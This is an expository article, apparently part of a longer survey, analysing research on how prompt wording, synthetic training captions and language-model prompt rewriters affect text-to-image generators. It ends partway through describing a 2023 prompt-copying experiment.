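When Stable Diffusion generated 16 images per caption, replacing single letters in the captions reduced the number of requested objects that a detector found by about 12 per cent. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it by 7 per cent. Rewriting the whole sentence, for example in a formal style or in the passive, changed it by less than 1 per cent. The smaller figures depended on the number of images per caption. A casual rewrite appeared to lose 1.4 per cent of the objects with four images and none with 16. These results suggest that ordinary paraphrases seldom made objects disappear, even in 2022, but counting objects doesn't measure changes in colour, layout or style.

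In 2023, researchers also searched for the word changes that damage an image most, using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect a model's output. Such a search finds the worst case, which may be a wording that no person or language model would use.

### Logically equivalent prompts

MetaLogic builds its paraphrases from the laws of logic, so no one has to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. It borrows a method from software testing. A tester who doesn't know the correct value of $\sin(x)$ can still check that a program gives the same result for $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(\pi-x)$. Similarly, "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat" should produce images with the same contents.

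Shen and colleagues generated 800 such pairs of prompts from templates and a few common nouns, such as cat, dog, apple and banana. Some pairs only reorder the objects, and others regroup them, use double negatives, or add positions and numbers. The object detector Florence-2 listed the objects in each image and their positions. A pair counted as a mismatch if its images differed in the objects shown or their number, or in their arrangement when the prompts gave positions. The open generator Flux.dev had mismatches in 59 per cent of pairs, and DALL-E 3 in 71 per cent.

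Flux.dev had a mismatch rate of 21 per cent for simple "and" prompts without positions. The rate averaged 63 per cent for prompts with vertical positions and reached 85 per cent for those with horizontal ones. Typical errors were missing, duplicated or misplaced objects. When the prompts were long and tangled, the generators sometimes wrote parts of the prompt into the picture. Few users would write such prompts, so the simple ones are a better guide to everyday use.

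These rates don't measure sensitivity to wording, because MetaLogic has no baseline for differences caused by the random seed. With 1,600 images from 800 pairs, each prompt had at most one image per generator, and the paper doesn't report how often two images from the same prompt would differ. Suppose a generator draws the right contents in 60 per cent of its images, whatever the wording, and no two wrong images are alike. Two images then match only if both are right, which happens in $0.6\times0.6$, or 36 per cent, of pairs. The mismatch rate would be 64 per cent, which is between the two published figures, even though wording had no effect.

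Some of the pairs also allow more than one correct picture. One template, of the form "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog," logically requires only that at least one of the animals be present. An image of a cat and an image of a dog both satisfy it, yet they count as a mismatch. Shen and colleagues recognise this problem for plain "or" prompts and try to design around it, but their double-negative prompts have the same problem. The template for numbers, as printed, pairs one cat and two dogs with two cats and one dog, which is a different scene. The example in the text is correct.

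Other sources of error are smaller or harder to judge. When Shen and colleagues inspected samples of the flagged pairs, about 90 per cent were real mismatches. DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts, so the researchers began each prompt with an instruction that included "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". This may not always have prevented rewriting, which could account for some of DALL-E 3's higher rate.

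*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustGen, a benchmark that can build new test prompts for each evaluation instead of keeping a fixed list. One module collects source material, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the cases so that the outcome depends less on any one phrasing. TrustGen tests the robustness of text-to-image generators with perturbed image descriptions. New prompts make it harder for developers to tune a generator to the test, but they make results from different dates harder to compare.

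Huang and colleagues tested a range of models, including language models and vision-language models, and most reached fairly high overall scores. But the overall score combines robustness with qualities such as truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy, so a generator could score well and still respond strongly to small changes in wording.

### When the same model writes the prompts and the scores

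Vemishetty and Arora tested image generators by having them redraw images from written descriptions, then comparing descriptions of the original and redrawn images. Each of their 9,216 source images shows a white square, circle or triangle in one quarter of a black background. They instructed GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to describe each image in no more than 60 words and to record the shape and its quarter. Three versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Janus Pro, another open model, drew new images from these descriptions, and GPT-4o described the results in the same way. Repeating these steps creates a description loop, but the first pass already shows what a generator loses.

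The results use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of images labelled "circle" that should be circles) and recall $R$ (the share of intended circles that get that label):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For shapes, the best score was 0.96, from Stable Diffusion at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At 512 by 512 pixels, the best score was 0.76. Scores for position were much lower. No version of Stable Diffusion scored above 0.41, and no version of Janus Pro scored above 0.5. Placing shapes in random quarters would score roughly 0.25. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale was 9, so the prompt should have strongly influenced the images.

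Vemishetty and Arora don't vary the wording while holding the meaning fixed, so their test measures how well generators follow prompts. Their second measure shows how an unsuitable score can mislead. They trained a network to reconstruct their shapes and measured the pixel error of its reconstructions against the original images. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the lowest error of the Stable Diffusion versions because it often produced blank images. If a shape covers 4 per cent of a black picture, a blank picture still matches the other 96 per cent of the pixels.

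Using GPT-4o in both roles creates a more general problem. Suppose a vision-language model mistakes squares with rounded corners for circles. It describes such a square as a circle, the generator draws a circle, and the model correctly labels the result a circle. The two descriptions agree, so the generator gets full marks for a picture of the wrong shape. A generator can also draw the right picture and lose marks because the model misreads it.

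Vemishetty and Arora could check GPT-4o's labels for the source images because they knew what those images contained. The labels had an F1 score of 1.0 for shape and 0.95 for position, so simple misreading can explain little of the poor result for positions. But the check covers only clean shapes, and GPT-4o may be less accurate on the broken or partial shapes that generated images also contain.

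The style of the prompts can bias a result even when every label is correct. A test with prompts from one language model measures how a generator handles that model's vocabulary, sentence structure and choice of details. If the generator learned from captions by the same model or a similar one, the prompts may suit it unusually well, and the result may not hold for prompts written by people. The same model is also likely to omit the same details from both the captions and the prompts. If it never mentions reflections in puddles, no prompt will include them and no score will drop when they are missing.

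A researcher can measure this bias by having each model score images made from its own prompts and from another model's prompts. In an invented example, model A gives images from its own prompts 0.90 and images from model B's prompts 0.78. Model B gives images from its own prompts 0.84 and images from A's prompts 0.80. The average is 0.87 when the same model writes and scores and 0.79 when different models do, so the bias is 0.08. Human judges avoid the problem but cost more. Albuquerque and colleagues had a language model propose the objects and attributes, but they checked the list themselves and had people judge the images.

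### When different prompts give the same image

A generator that ignored its prompts would have a wording sensitivity of zero, which would look like a perfect result. The test must therefore also compare prompts that mean different things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that images for unrelated prompts are 0.62 apart and images for the same prompt are 0.20 apart. The response to meaning is then 0.42, seven times the 0.06 in the earlier example. If images for unrelated prompts were only 0.22 apart, the response would be 0.02, and the prompts would hardly affect the images.

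In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) describe pictures that Midjourney, a commercial generator, repeatedly produces for unrelated prompts. They call these pictures default images. To produce such images, the researchers wrote 130 short prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 resulting images by eye and found ten recurring pictures, including one of a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat.

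All the images in this experiment used the same seed, which probably made them more alike. A prompt the generator can't interpret does little to change the picture, so the starting noise, which the seed determines, has more influence. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs. Adding familiar words to the prompt usually made the default image disappear, because the generator could draw what those words described instead.

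Simonen and colleagues collected 757,728 Midjourney images from 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters to find out whether default images also occur in ordinary use. Most of these images had random seeds. A program grouped images with similar CLIP embeddings and dropped groups whose prompts shared a word too often or had similar meanings. It kept 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, just under 5 per cent of the total.

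That share doesn't estimate how common default images are, because the collection leaves out all longer prompts and the result depends on the thresholds. Some groups may also be coincidences, since a few portraits or cityscapes among so many images will look alike even if the generator followed each prompt. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment turned up in the large collection, which suggests that they depended heavily on the fixed seed. The large collection is better evidence that unrelated prompts can lead to similar pictures.

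In a survey of 48 people, one default image received an average rating of 2.4 out of 7, and an image that matched its prompt received 4.6. The survey used only one picture of each kind, so the difference may partly reflect the pictures themselves. For another image, the researchers replaced "raven" in the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the picture, then showed people the original prompt. It still received 4.9. Users may not notice that a word had no effect if the picture still looks plausible. Simonen and colleagues suggest that prompt rewriting in some commercial systems already helps to mask or vary default images.

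Similar images are less surprising when their prompts are similar. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic grouped Civiverse prompts by the number of words they shared and found that groups with more shared words tended to have more similar images, with a correlation of 0.33. When they measured prompt similarity with CLIP text embeddings instead, the correlation was 0.43. Squaring these figures gives 0.11 and 0.18, so each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in image similarity between groups.

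They also compared the variety of words in the prompts with the variety of the images, measured by the Vendi score. Each sample contained 10,000 prompts and their images from one month and one of three groups of users. Samples with a larger effective number of words tended to have more varied images (correlation 0.52), while those that repeated more four-word sequences tended to have less varied images (correlation −0.54). The ratio of different words to total words had no clear relationship with the Vendi score.

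These correlations don't show that repeated wording makes images alike. Two prompts that share 16 of 20 words usually describe much the same subject, so even a generator insensitive to wording would produce similar images for them. The models also changed over the same months. Pony Diffusion XL introduced a fixed set of quality tags and had its own visual style, which could have made both the prompts and the images more uniform. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to use one model, keep the requested scenes the same, and vary only how much wording the prompts share.

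## How the captions used in training decide which prompts work

Princeton University researchers ran a more controlled test of prompt length for *i1*, their open generator. They compared versions of one generator trained on different captions, varying the length of the prompts but not the scenes requested. The version trained only on paragraph-long captions did badly on short prompts. Its score nearly tripled when each prompt was written 12 times in a row, although the copies added nothing to the description.

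Generators didn't always learn from paragraphs. Until about 2023, most of their captions came straight from the web.

### From web captions to synthetic ones

Stable Diffusion's training captions were mainly alt text, which web pages attach to images for people who can't see them. Alt text often gives a picture's purpose but not its appearance. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) describes portraits whose alt text names the sitter and the photographer but mentions neither the clothes nor the background. A pattern of tropical birds had the alt text "GraphicRiver Toucan Pattern 7750027". For the same image, the paper's own captioning model generated a caption describing a seamless pattern of toucans and tropical flowers on a beige background.

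For RECAP, the method developed by Segalis and colleagues, people wrote a short caption and a more detailed one for each of 100 images. The researchers used these captions to adapt PaLI, a vision-language model, and had it write new captions for 10 million photographs. They then continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the photographs, with an equal mix of short and long new captions. They gave a control version the same images and amount of training, but with the original alt text.

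Human raters judged whether each image followed the prompt without major deformities. For prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, 48.1 per cent of the images from the RECAP version passed, compared with 33.4 per cent for the control and 29.3 per cent for the original Stable Diffusion. On DrawBench, a set of harder prompts, 22.1 per cent passed for RECAP, 13.2 per cent for the control and 15.6 per cent for the original. Since the control also had extra training on the same pictures, that training explains little of the gain.

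Training on short captions did more to make the images resemble MS-COCO photographs, while training on long captions did more to make the model draw the requested objects. The version trained only on short captions, which averaged 5.9 words, had an FID of 14.85, against 17.53 for the control, but drew the requested objects only slightly more often (82.0 against 80.9 per cent). The version trained only on long captions, which averaged 21.3 words, had an FID of 15.61 and drew the requested objects 86.2 per cent of the time. The version trained on a mix of both did about as well on each measure as the better of these two.

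OpenAI also used an automatic captioning system for DALL-E 3 in 2023. Segalis and colleagues call its main ideas very similar to their own. Most developers have since trained on synthetic captions.

Synthetic captions moved the training text away from what many people type. Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepted only 77 tokens, so a "long" caption in RECAP was one or two sentences. Newer encoders accept more, and developers now train on whole paragraphs, while the human prompts in DiffusionDB averaged 38 tokens. The vocabulary also changed, because a description of what is visible rarely needs to include "trending on artstation" or an artist's name. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a lack of world knowledge as one weakness of synthetic captions. Meituan's LongCat team therefore identifies celebrities, fictional characters, brands and species in its training images and includes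 their names in the captions.

RECAP's captions were closer to MS-COCO captions than alt text was, and Segalis and colleagues took this as a sign that RECAP's captions were also closer to users' prompts. But MS-COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, so the comparison doesn't cover prompts made of tags.

### Long captions and short prompts

For the caption experiments in *i1*, the Princeton team used a small generator with 0.89 billion weights that made 256-by-256-pixel images. It trained on 13.7 million images from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photographs. A vision-language model wrote a paragraph about each image and, separately, one short sentence. The team then trained six versions of the generator with different shares of long captions.

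The test prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark that checks for a fixed set of objects, attributes and relations. Each version received the original short prompts, the same prompts repeated 4, 12 or 20 times, and rewritten prompts. For the rewrites, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, expanded each prompt into a descriptive paragraph that had to keep every item. The scores run from 0 to 1, and each column gives the results for one share of long captions in training:

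| Prompt | 0% long | 20% long | 40% long | 60% long | 80% long | 100% long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 4 copies | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 12 copies | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 20 copies | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Rewritten | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With only long captions in training, the generator scored 0.17 on the original prompts and 0.49 when each prompt was repeated 12 times. Repeating "a market in the rain" adds no information, so at least part of the low score on the original prompts must come from their length. The version trained only on short captions got worse with repetition, and its score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 with 20 copies. When a fifth of the training captions were long, the score with 20 copies was 0.50.

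Four copies helped every version, including the one trained only on short captions (from 0.47 to 0.55), so matching the length of the captions doesn't explain everything. Repetition may also strengthen the influence of the words that name the objects. If this effect added 0.08 for every version, it would account for 0.08 of the 0.31 that the version trained only on long captions gained from four copies, and length would account for the other 0.23. This estimate is rough, because four copies may already have been too long for the version trained on short captions.

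Rewriting raised the score of the version trained only on long captions to 0.73, well above its best score with repeated prompts. A rewritten prompt has the sentence structure of a caption and adds details, either of which could help. Rewriting also raised the version trained only on short captions from 0.47 to 0.60, although its training captions looked nothing like paragraphs. The team could have separated the effect of length from that of content by padding the prompts with fluent sentences that added nothing visible.

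The developers concluded that training on long captions and rewriting short prompts works best, and they trained the final i1 model that way. Their scores support rewriting more clearly than they support leaving out short captions. With rewritten prompts, the versions trained on 60, 80 and 100 per cent long captions all scored 0.73. With the original prompts, the 60 per cent version scored 0.37, more than twice the score of the version trained only on long captions. Training on short captions may worsen results on detailed prompts, but this comparison covers only GenEval. The scores don't change smoothly from one mix to the next, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

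The RECAP model trained on long captions had no such trouble with MS-COCO prompts, which averaged about ten words. Its long captions were only about twice that length, and Stable Diffusion had been trained on alt text before it was trained on them.

### Mixed captions or longer prompts

Developers can include short captions in the training data, lengthen prompts before they reach the generator, or do both. The *Wan* team lengthens prompts to match its long training captions. The final i1 model also relies on a rewriter, with a target length of 75 to 150 words. The rewriter's instructions include separate rules for detailed prompts, because always expanding them could make them longer than the training captions.

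*LongCat-Image Technical Report* describes a generator with six billion weights that uses both approaches. Each training image has captions at four levels of detail, and the training program picks one at random:

- a list of the main things in the picture, with a probability of 5 per cent
- short phrases about their most noticeable features, 10 per cent
- a description of the whole scene, 20 per cent
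- a detailed description that includes photographic qualities and names, 65 per cent.

If training used the picture of the market 100 times, the caption would be as brief as "market stalls, umbrellas" about five times and would be the fullest description about 65 times. The LongCat team still recommends rewriting users' prompts, because they are short and often ambiguous. The team uses the generator's own text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, as the rewriter, which avoids the delay and extra software of an outside service.

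The two approaches can produce different images from the same request. Suppose that a short prompt $s$ is compatible with many long captions $\ell$, and that each long caption includes everything in the short one. The images that fit the short prompt then follow the distribution

$$p(x\mid s)=\sum_\ell p(\ell\mid s)\,p(x\mid\ell)$$

where $p(\ell\mid s)$ is the share of each long description among the scenes that fit $s$. A generator trained on short captions can learn the left-hand side directly. With a rewriter, the generator supplies $p(x\mid\ell)$, but the language model replaces $p(\ell\mid s)$ with its own preferences.

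In an invented example, 60 per cent of the images of rainy markets in the training data show daytime scenes, 30 per cent show dusk and 10 per cent show covered halls. If the rewriter adds dusk to nine prompts out of ten, about 90 per cent of the generated images will show dusk, even if the generator learned the right proportions. A generator given the short prompt directly could produce a mix closer to 60, 30 and 10, although guidance would still favour the most recognisable markets.

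### Errors and omissions in captions

A longer caption has more room for mistakes. A caption's precision is the share of its claims that are true of the image, and its recall is the share of the image's contents that it mentions correctly. If a picture contains ten things worth naming, and a caption names three of them plus one that isn't there, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/10.

Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, tested the effect of each on a generator. They used 8,012 images for which people had described both the whole picture and separate regions of it. Adding up to three regional descriptions raised the average number of nouns per caption from 12.3 to 35.2. To lower precision, a language model altered some of the sentences so that they were still mostly true but contained a few errors. Cheng and colleagues then adapted the generator PixArt-α to each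 set of captions and used automatic tests of colour, shape, texture, position and other relations. The average scores included:

| Sentences without added errors | No regional descriptions | Three regional descriptions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a caption's accuracy (precision) matters more than how much of the image it describes (recall). Training on accurate captions without regional descriptions led to a score of 0.320, compared with 0.300 for captions with three regional descriptions and errors in every sentence. But few developers would use captions with that many errors. When only a quarter of the sentences had added errors, captions with three regional descriptions led to a score of 0.336, higher than the shorter captions with no added errors. At similar error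 rates, more detail can be worth some extra mistakes.

Caption errors were especially damaging for colour. Without regional descriptions, the colour score was 0.184 when every sentence had errors and 0.344 when none did. If captions often describe blue umbrellas as red, the generator learns a weaker link between the word "red" and the colour, so the word will have less effect in a prompt.

Cheng and colleagues also compared captions from three vision-language models by training two Stable Diffusion models on them. BLIP-2 named an average of 2.1 things per caption, with an accuracy score of 0.93, while UForm named 6.5, with a score of 0.83. Both generators did slightly better with BLIP-2's captions than with UForm's, which fits the argument for precision. They did best with captions from LLaVA, which named 4.9 things and scored 0.91. LLaVA was slightly less accurate than BLIP-2 but named more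 than twice as many things, so its captions also show the value of recall. The accuracy scores may favour LLaVA, because another version of LLaVA assigned them.

The choice of captioning model also had a large effect in the *i1* experiments, which compared five models. The captions that produced better generators tended to be longer, so accuracy alone may not explain the difference. The training program cuts each image to a square, so a caption written for the full image can mention things outside the square, but these errors made little difference. A generator trained on captions of the full images scored 83.2 on DPG-Bench, which uses detailed prompts, compared with 83.7 for one trained on captions of the squares. On PRISM-Bench, which also rates appearance, the full-image captions did slightly better.

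### Lost variety

A set of captions can be monotonous even if every caption is accurate. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) found that synthetic captions were individually less noisy than web captions but less varied as a set. A million captions from one model, OpenCLIP-CoCa, contained 4.45 million different three-word sequences. After further training on MS-COCO, whose captions all have much the same style, the model produced 1.81 million in the same number of captions.

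Nguyen and colleagues then trained CLIP models on both sets. The less varied captions lowered accuracy at classifying ImageNet images from 32.1 to 25.2 per cent, but raised the score for matching images with sentences from 39.5 to 54.2 per cent. Lost variety may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy, because these captions also matched their images less closely according to CLIP. The effect on an image generator may differ, because it draws images instead of recognising them.

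Words missing from the training captions may not work in users' prompts. If the captioning model always writes "cobblestones", "setts" can work only if the text encoder gives it a similar meaning. Keeping some web captions preserves more of these unusual words. In the Amazon study *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) used the original alt text half the time and one of five synthetic captions the other half. Across 610 million images, the synthetic captions raised the average number of different nouns per image from 6.5 to 12.2, but raised the number of different nouns in the whole collection only from 1.7 to 2.0 million.

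When the model was trained on 250 million of these images, adding synthetic captions raised its TIFA score, which measures how well generated images follow their prompts, from 0.810 to 0.835. That score came from choosing at random among the five captions. Always using the caption the captioning model was most confident in scored nearly as high, at 0.833. With the random choice, FID rose from 17.9 to 18.9, which means the generated images were slightly less similar to the real photographs.

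Using several captions per image also made little difference in *i1* when there were plenty of images. Five paragraphs per image instead of one raised the PRISM-Bench score from 50.8 to 51.9, while the DPG-Bench score fell from 83.7 to 83.6. Extra captions helped more when there were fewer images. With the full set of 13.7 million images, each appeared about 19 times during training. With 0.4 million, each would appear 640 times, or about 128 times with each of five captions. Scores fell only a little at that size, especially with five captions, but dropped substantially with 0.1 million images.

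The LongCat team observed that captions from the same vision-language model often have similar structures and lengths, so it varies the model as well as the level of detail across its five captions. Qwen2.5-VL writes the lists and phrases, InternVL2.5 describes the whole scene, and a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-VL writes the most detailed captions.

### Benchmark scores and what users see

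Most of these results come from automatic tests of small or older generators. The i1 caption experiments used one small model design and one collection of images. The final i1 model has three billion weights, compared with 20 billion for Qwen-Image. The i1 developers leave open whether their findings hold for much larger generators.

The rewriter made little difference in tests with two other generators, Lumina-Image 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On DPG-Bench, Lumina's score fell from 87.2 to 85.4, and Stable Diffusion's rose from 84.1 to 84.4. But the prompts in this test were already long, so the results don't show how either generator handles short ones.

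GenEval is a questionable guide to quality. *i1* cites evidence that GenEval scores may not agree with human judgement, and that training on one dataset can raise them without improving results on other benchmarks. In *i1*'s comparison of generators, a version of BLIP3o-NEXT scored 0.90 on GenEval, ahead of Qwen-Image at 0.87, but on PRISM-Bench it scored 57.5, well behind Qwen-Image at 73.9.

A rewriter can also produce prompts that suit the test better than they suit the user. The rewriting instructions for the final i1 model require plain backgrounds and clear gaps between objects, so that object detectors can tell the objects apart. One example turns "Four zebras" into four animals standing side by side with no overlapping bodies. A detector can count them easily, but someone who wanted zebras crowding around a waterhole would get the wrong picture. The simpler instructions in the caption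 experiment did not include these requirements, though they did require every item to be clearly visible.

The i1 developers didn't test human preferences. They acknowledge that their images look noticeably worse than those of leading generators such as Qwen-Image, despite close benchmark scores (86.7 against 88.3 on DPG-Bench). RECAP has the best human evidence here, but it concerns a generator from 2022, and its raters judged whether images followed the prompt. Neither those ratings nor GenEval measured how varied the images were.

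## When rewriting prompts with a language model helps and when it harms

A prompt rewriter has to guess any details the user didn't specify. If someone asks for "a market in the rain" with no particular market in mind, almost any plausible guess will do. If they want to recreate a photograph, most guesses will be wrong. Developers mostly test rewriters on requests that leave many details open, and they report clear gains. But when researchers asked people to copy a given picture, using a rewriter removed more than half of the benefit of a better generator.

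### From the request to the image

The rewriter in *Qwen-Image-PE* first reasons in writing about what to keep and what to add, then writes the new prompt and chooses the picture's aspect ratio. For the market, it might write that the stalls and the rain are fixed but the time of day is open, then set the scene at dusk in the new prompt. The rewriter's output is partly random, so one request can lead to several prompts, and each prompt to many images. The generator receives only the new prompt and the aspect ratio, so it can't restore anything the rewriter dropped.

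The rewriter's instructions or training examples determine what it may add. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, received for writing training examples for a Tencent rewriter. Gemini must keep the subject, its colour, size and position, and any words meant to appear in the picture. It may explain specialist terms and pick a style if the request names none. The new prompt must start with an overview, then describe each object from the whole to its parts, and end with the style.

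Even these detailed rules can be interpreted in more than one way. One is to assume a photographic style when the request gives no style, and another is not to treat the picture as a photo unless the request asks for one.

Some additions only spell out what the request implies. In an example from the same paper, the user asks for the capital of China and its national flower in the background. The rewriter infers Beijing and peonies, but its choice of a palace to represent Beijing is a guess. A rewriter can also resolve ambiguous pronouns. One test prompt reads "The large ball broke the table because it was made of metal." If the new prompt describes a metal ball, the generator no longer has to work out what "it" refers to.

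### Learning from detailed captions

A general language model with good instructions already helps. On Qwen-Image-Bench, prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the score of the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 from 54.36 to 60.10. The Qwen team also trained a rewriter on descriptions of well-designed images.

Like the rewriter for Qwen-Image-2.0, this one learns to recover a detailed image description from a short request. The request is either the original request for the image or a short caption that the team made vaguer and messier. A language model then sees both the request and the description and writes the reasoning that connects them. The rewriter learns to produce the reasoning and the description from the request alone.

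The team trained its larger rewriter, which has 397 billion weights, in two ways to test whether the images matter. One version learned to imitate a vision-language model's expansions of requests, and the other learned to imitate the same model's descriptions of images. The team then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the rewriter tries out prompts and learns from scores for the resulting images.

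| Prompts given to Qwen-Image-2.1 | Overall score |
|---|---:|
| Original requests | 54.36 |
| From a rewriter trained on expanded requests | 59.86 |
| From a rewriter trained on image descriptions | 61.52 |
| After reinforcement learning, images scored one at a time | 61.36 |
| After reinforcement learning, images scored side by side | 62.17 |

Expanding the requests accounts for 5.50 points of the gain, learning from image descriptions for another 1.66, and the better form of reinforcement learning for 0.65. The final version improved "creative generation" most, from 54.47 to 70.89, and technical quality least, from 55.09 to 57.95. Its score for matching the request also rose, from 54.59 to 62.63, so on average the extra detail did not make the images less faithful to what the user had asked for.

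Expert annotators who compared images for 500 requests also preferred those from the rewritten prompts. The share who preferred them exceeded the share who preferred images from the original prompts by 35 percentage points. Against images from GPT-5.5's prompts, the lead was 17 points. But annotators who judge somebody else's request can't know what that person had in mind.

The rewriter also helped four generators whose training captions the team had not used. The larger version raised their scores by 3.86 to 8.03 points, and on HunyuanImage-2.1 it scored 51.66, compared with 48.59 for the generator's own rewriter. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on copying one generator's caption style. It may still depend on the length and detail of the prompts, since these generators may also have been trained on long captions.

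Rewriting lowered the scores when the training captions contained too little detail. The team trained a smaller rewriter on captions at four levels of detail, with 50,000 examples each time. The scores were 44.65, 51.36, 55.39 and 57.31, and the two sparser levels scored below the original requests. A rewriter with only two billion weights also scored below the original requests, at 49.56. Weak rewriters, and those that imitate sparse captions, may do worse because they leave out things the user asked for.

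A detailed caption can also include too much incidental detail. If the photograph behind "a market in the rain" shows a blue bicycle, its caption mentions the bicycle, and a rewriter trained on that caption learns to invent one. *Prune to Expand* tests whether captions that produce better images also make better training examples. It uses two sets of 10,000 examples, each consisting of a short prompt and a caption. The first set contains the captions that improved the image most, and the second contains those that improved it least. The average improvement on HPS v2, an automatic score that predicts which images people prefer, was 3.20 in the first set and 0.13 in the second.

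Despite that difference, the two sets produced almost equally good rewriters. On 200 new prompts, images scored 27.27 with the rewriter trained on the large improvements and 27.13 with the other, compared with 26.21 without rewriting. Apparently, much of what makes a caption useful to a generator is of little use to a rewriter, which doesn't have access to the photograph.

The developers then removed sentences that had little to do with the short prompt. When a language model cut freely, the score dropped from 27.27 to 26.46. When they accepted only cuts that lowered an image's score by no more than 0.1, the overall score rose to 27.59. Larger cuts failed this check more often, so the final method skips the image test and limits how much text can be removed. A language model writes three versions of each caption, aiming to remove 20, 40 and 60 per cent of it. The program picks the shortest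 version that removes no more than 40 per cent and leaves the remaining sentences unchanged.

With 60,000 training images and 800 test prompts, training the rewriter on shortened captions instead of full ones gave a small gain. For the generator Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, the average HPS v2 score was 26.85 without rewriting, 26.98 with an untrained rewriter, 27.10 after training on full captions and 27.26 after training on shortened ones. Writing five or nine shortened versions per caption instead of three, which should make little difference, gave 27.14 and 27.33. The 0.16 gain from shortening is therefore no larger than the variation between nearly equivalent settings. Better evidence for shortening is that it beat full captions in 12 of 16 comparisons across four generators and four kinds of picture.

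Training the rewriter on full captions sometimes gave worse results than leaving it untrained. For designs drawn by BAGEL, an open generator, the score fell from 27.34 to 27.12 with full captions but rose to 27.42 with shortened ones. For portraits by Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, full captions lowered PickScore, another predictor of human preference, from 23.86 to 23.45, and shortened captions recovered almost none of the loss.

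*Prune to Expand* also reports that the GenEval score rose from 43.30 out of 100 without rewriting to 74.23 with the finished rewriter. This comparison doesn't show that shortening the captions helped. The gain resembles the recovery of short-prompt scores in *i1*, where a generator trained on long captions also needed long prompts.

### Learning from scores on images

A rewriter trained only to imitate captions gets no feedback on the images its prompts produce. *PromptEnhancer* adds that feedback. Tencent first trained its seven-billion-parameter rewriter to imitate 485,119 examples of requests with reasoning and expanded prompts. Annotators had chosen among several prompts for each request by looking at the resulting images.

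In the reinforcement learning stage, the rewriter proposes eight prompts for each request. The generator, whose weights don't change, draws an image from each. A separate model called AlignEvaluator then scores how well each image fits the original request. The method, group relative policy optimization, compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

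Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. If four prompts scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average would be 0.7 and the values of $A_i$ would be about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the rewriter more likely to write prompts like the best one and less likely to write prompts like the worst.

AlignEvaluator learned from scores for 24 aspects of a picture. The aspects include negation ("no scallions" on a bowl of noodles), counting, facial expressions, the position of text, and resemblance (a lake shaped like a guitar). With HunyuanImage 2.1, the rewriter raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on average. Accuracy improved for 20 aspects, stayed the same for two and fell slightly for two.

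The largest gains were 17.3 points for resemblance, 17.2 for impossible scenes, 15.0 for counting and 13.9 for working out what a pronoun refers to. In all of these, a rewriter can replace a prompt that requires reasoning with a plain description. Scores fell in two categories, by 0.7 points for text layout and 0.9 for interactions without contact, such as one person looking at another.

These results have two weaknesses. The test covers the same 24 aspects that the training rewarded, so the gain may be smaller for other qualities. The test also compares the finished rewriter with no rewriting, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. On Qwen-Image-Bench, with Qwen's own generator, Tencent's two rewriters for HunyuanImage-2.1 raised the score from 54.36 to 55.96 and 57.13. GPT-5.5 raised it more without special training.

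The Qwen results suggest that reinforcement learning can contribute little and that its contribution depends on the quality of the scores. A judging model scored lighting, composition, layout and detail, and a separate score measured whether the image still fit the request. When the judge saw one image at a time, it agreed with human choices between two images 50.9 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and training with its scores slightly lowered the result. When it saw all the candidates for a request together, it agreed 59.1 per cent of the time, and the result rose by 0.65 points.

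### When people want a particular picture

None of these tests lets users compare the generated image with the one they wanted. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, made that comparison possible by giving people a picture to copy. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses, and ran the experiment online from 12 to 19 December 2023.

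The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. Each person saw one of 15 target images, which included marketing pictures, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. They had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the best fifth earned $8 more. A random draw assigned each person to one of three groups:

- DALL-E 2, an older generator that used the prompts as written
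- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged, the "verbatim" group
- DALL-E 3 with its default setting at the time, in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts.

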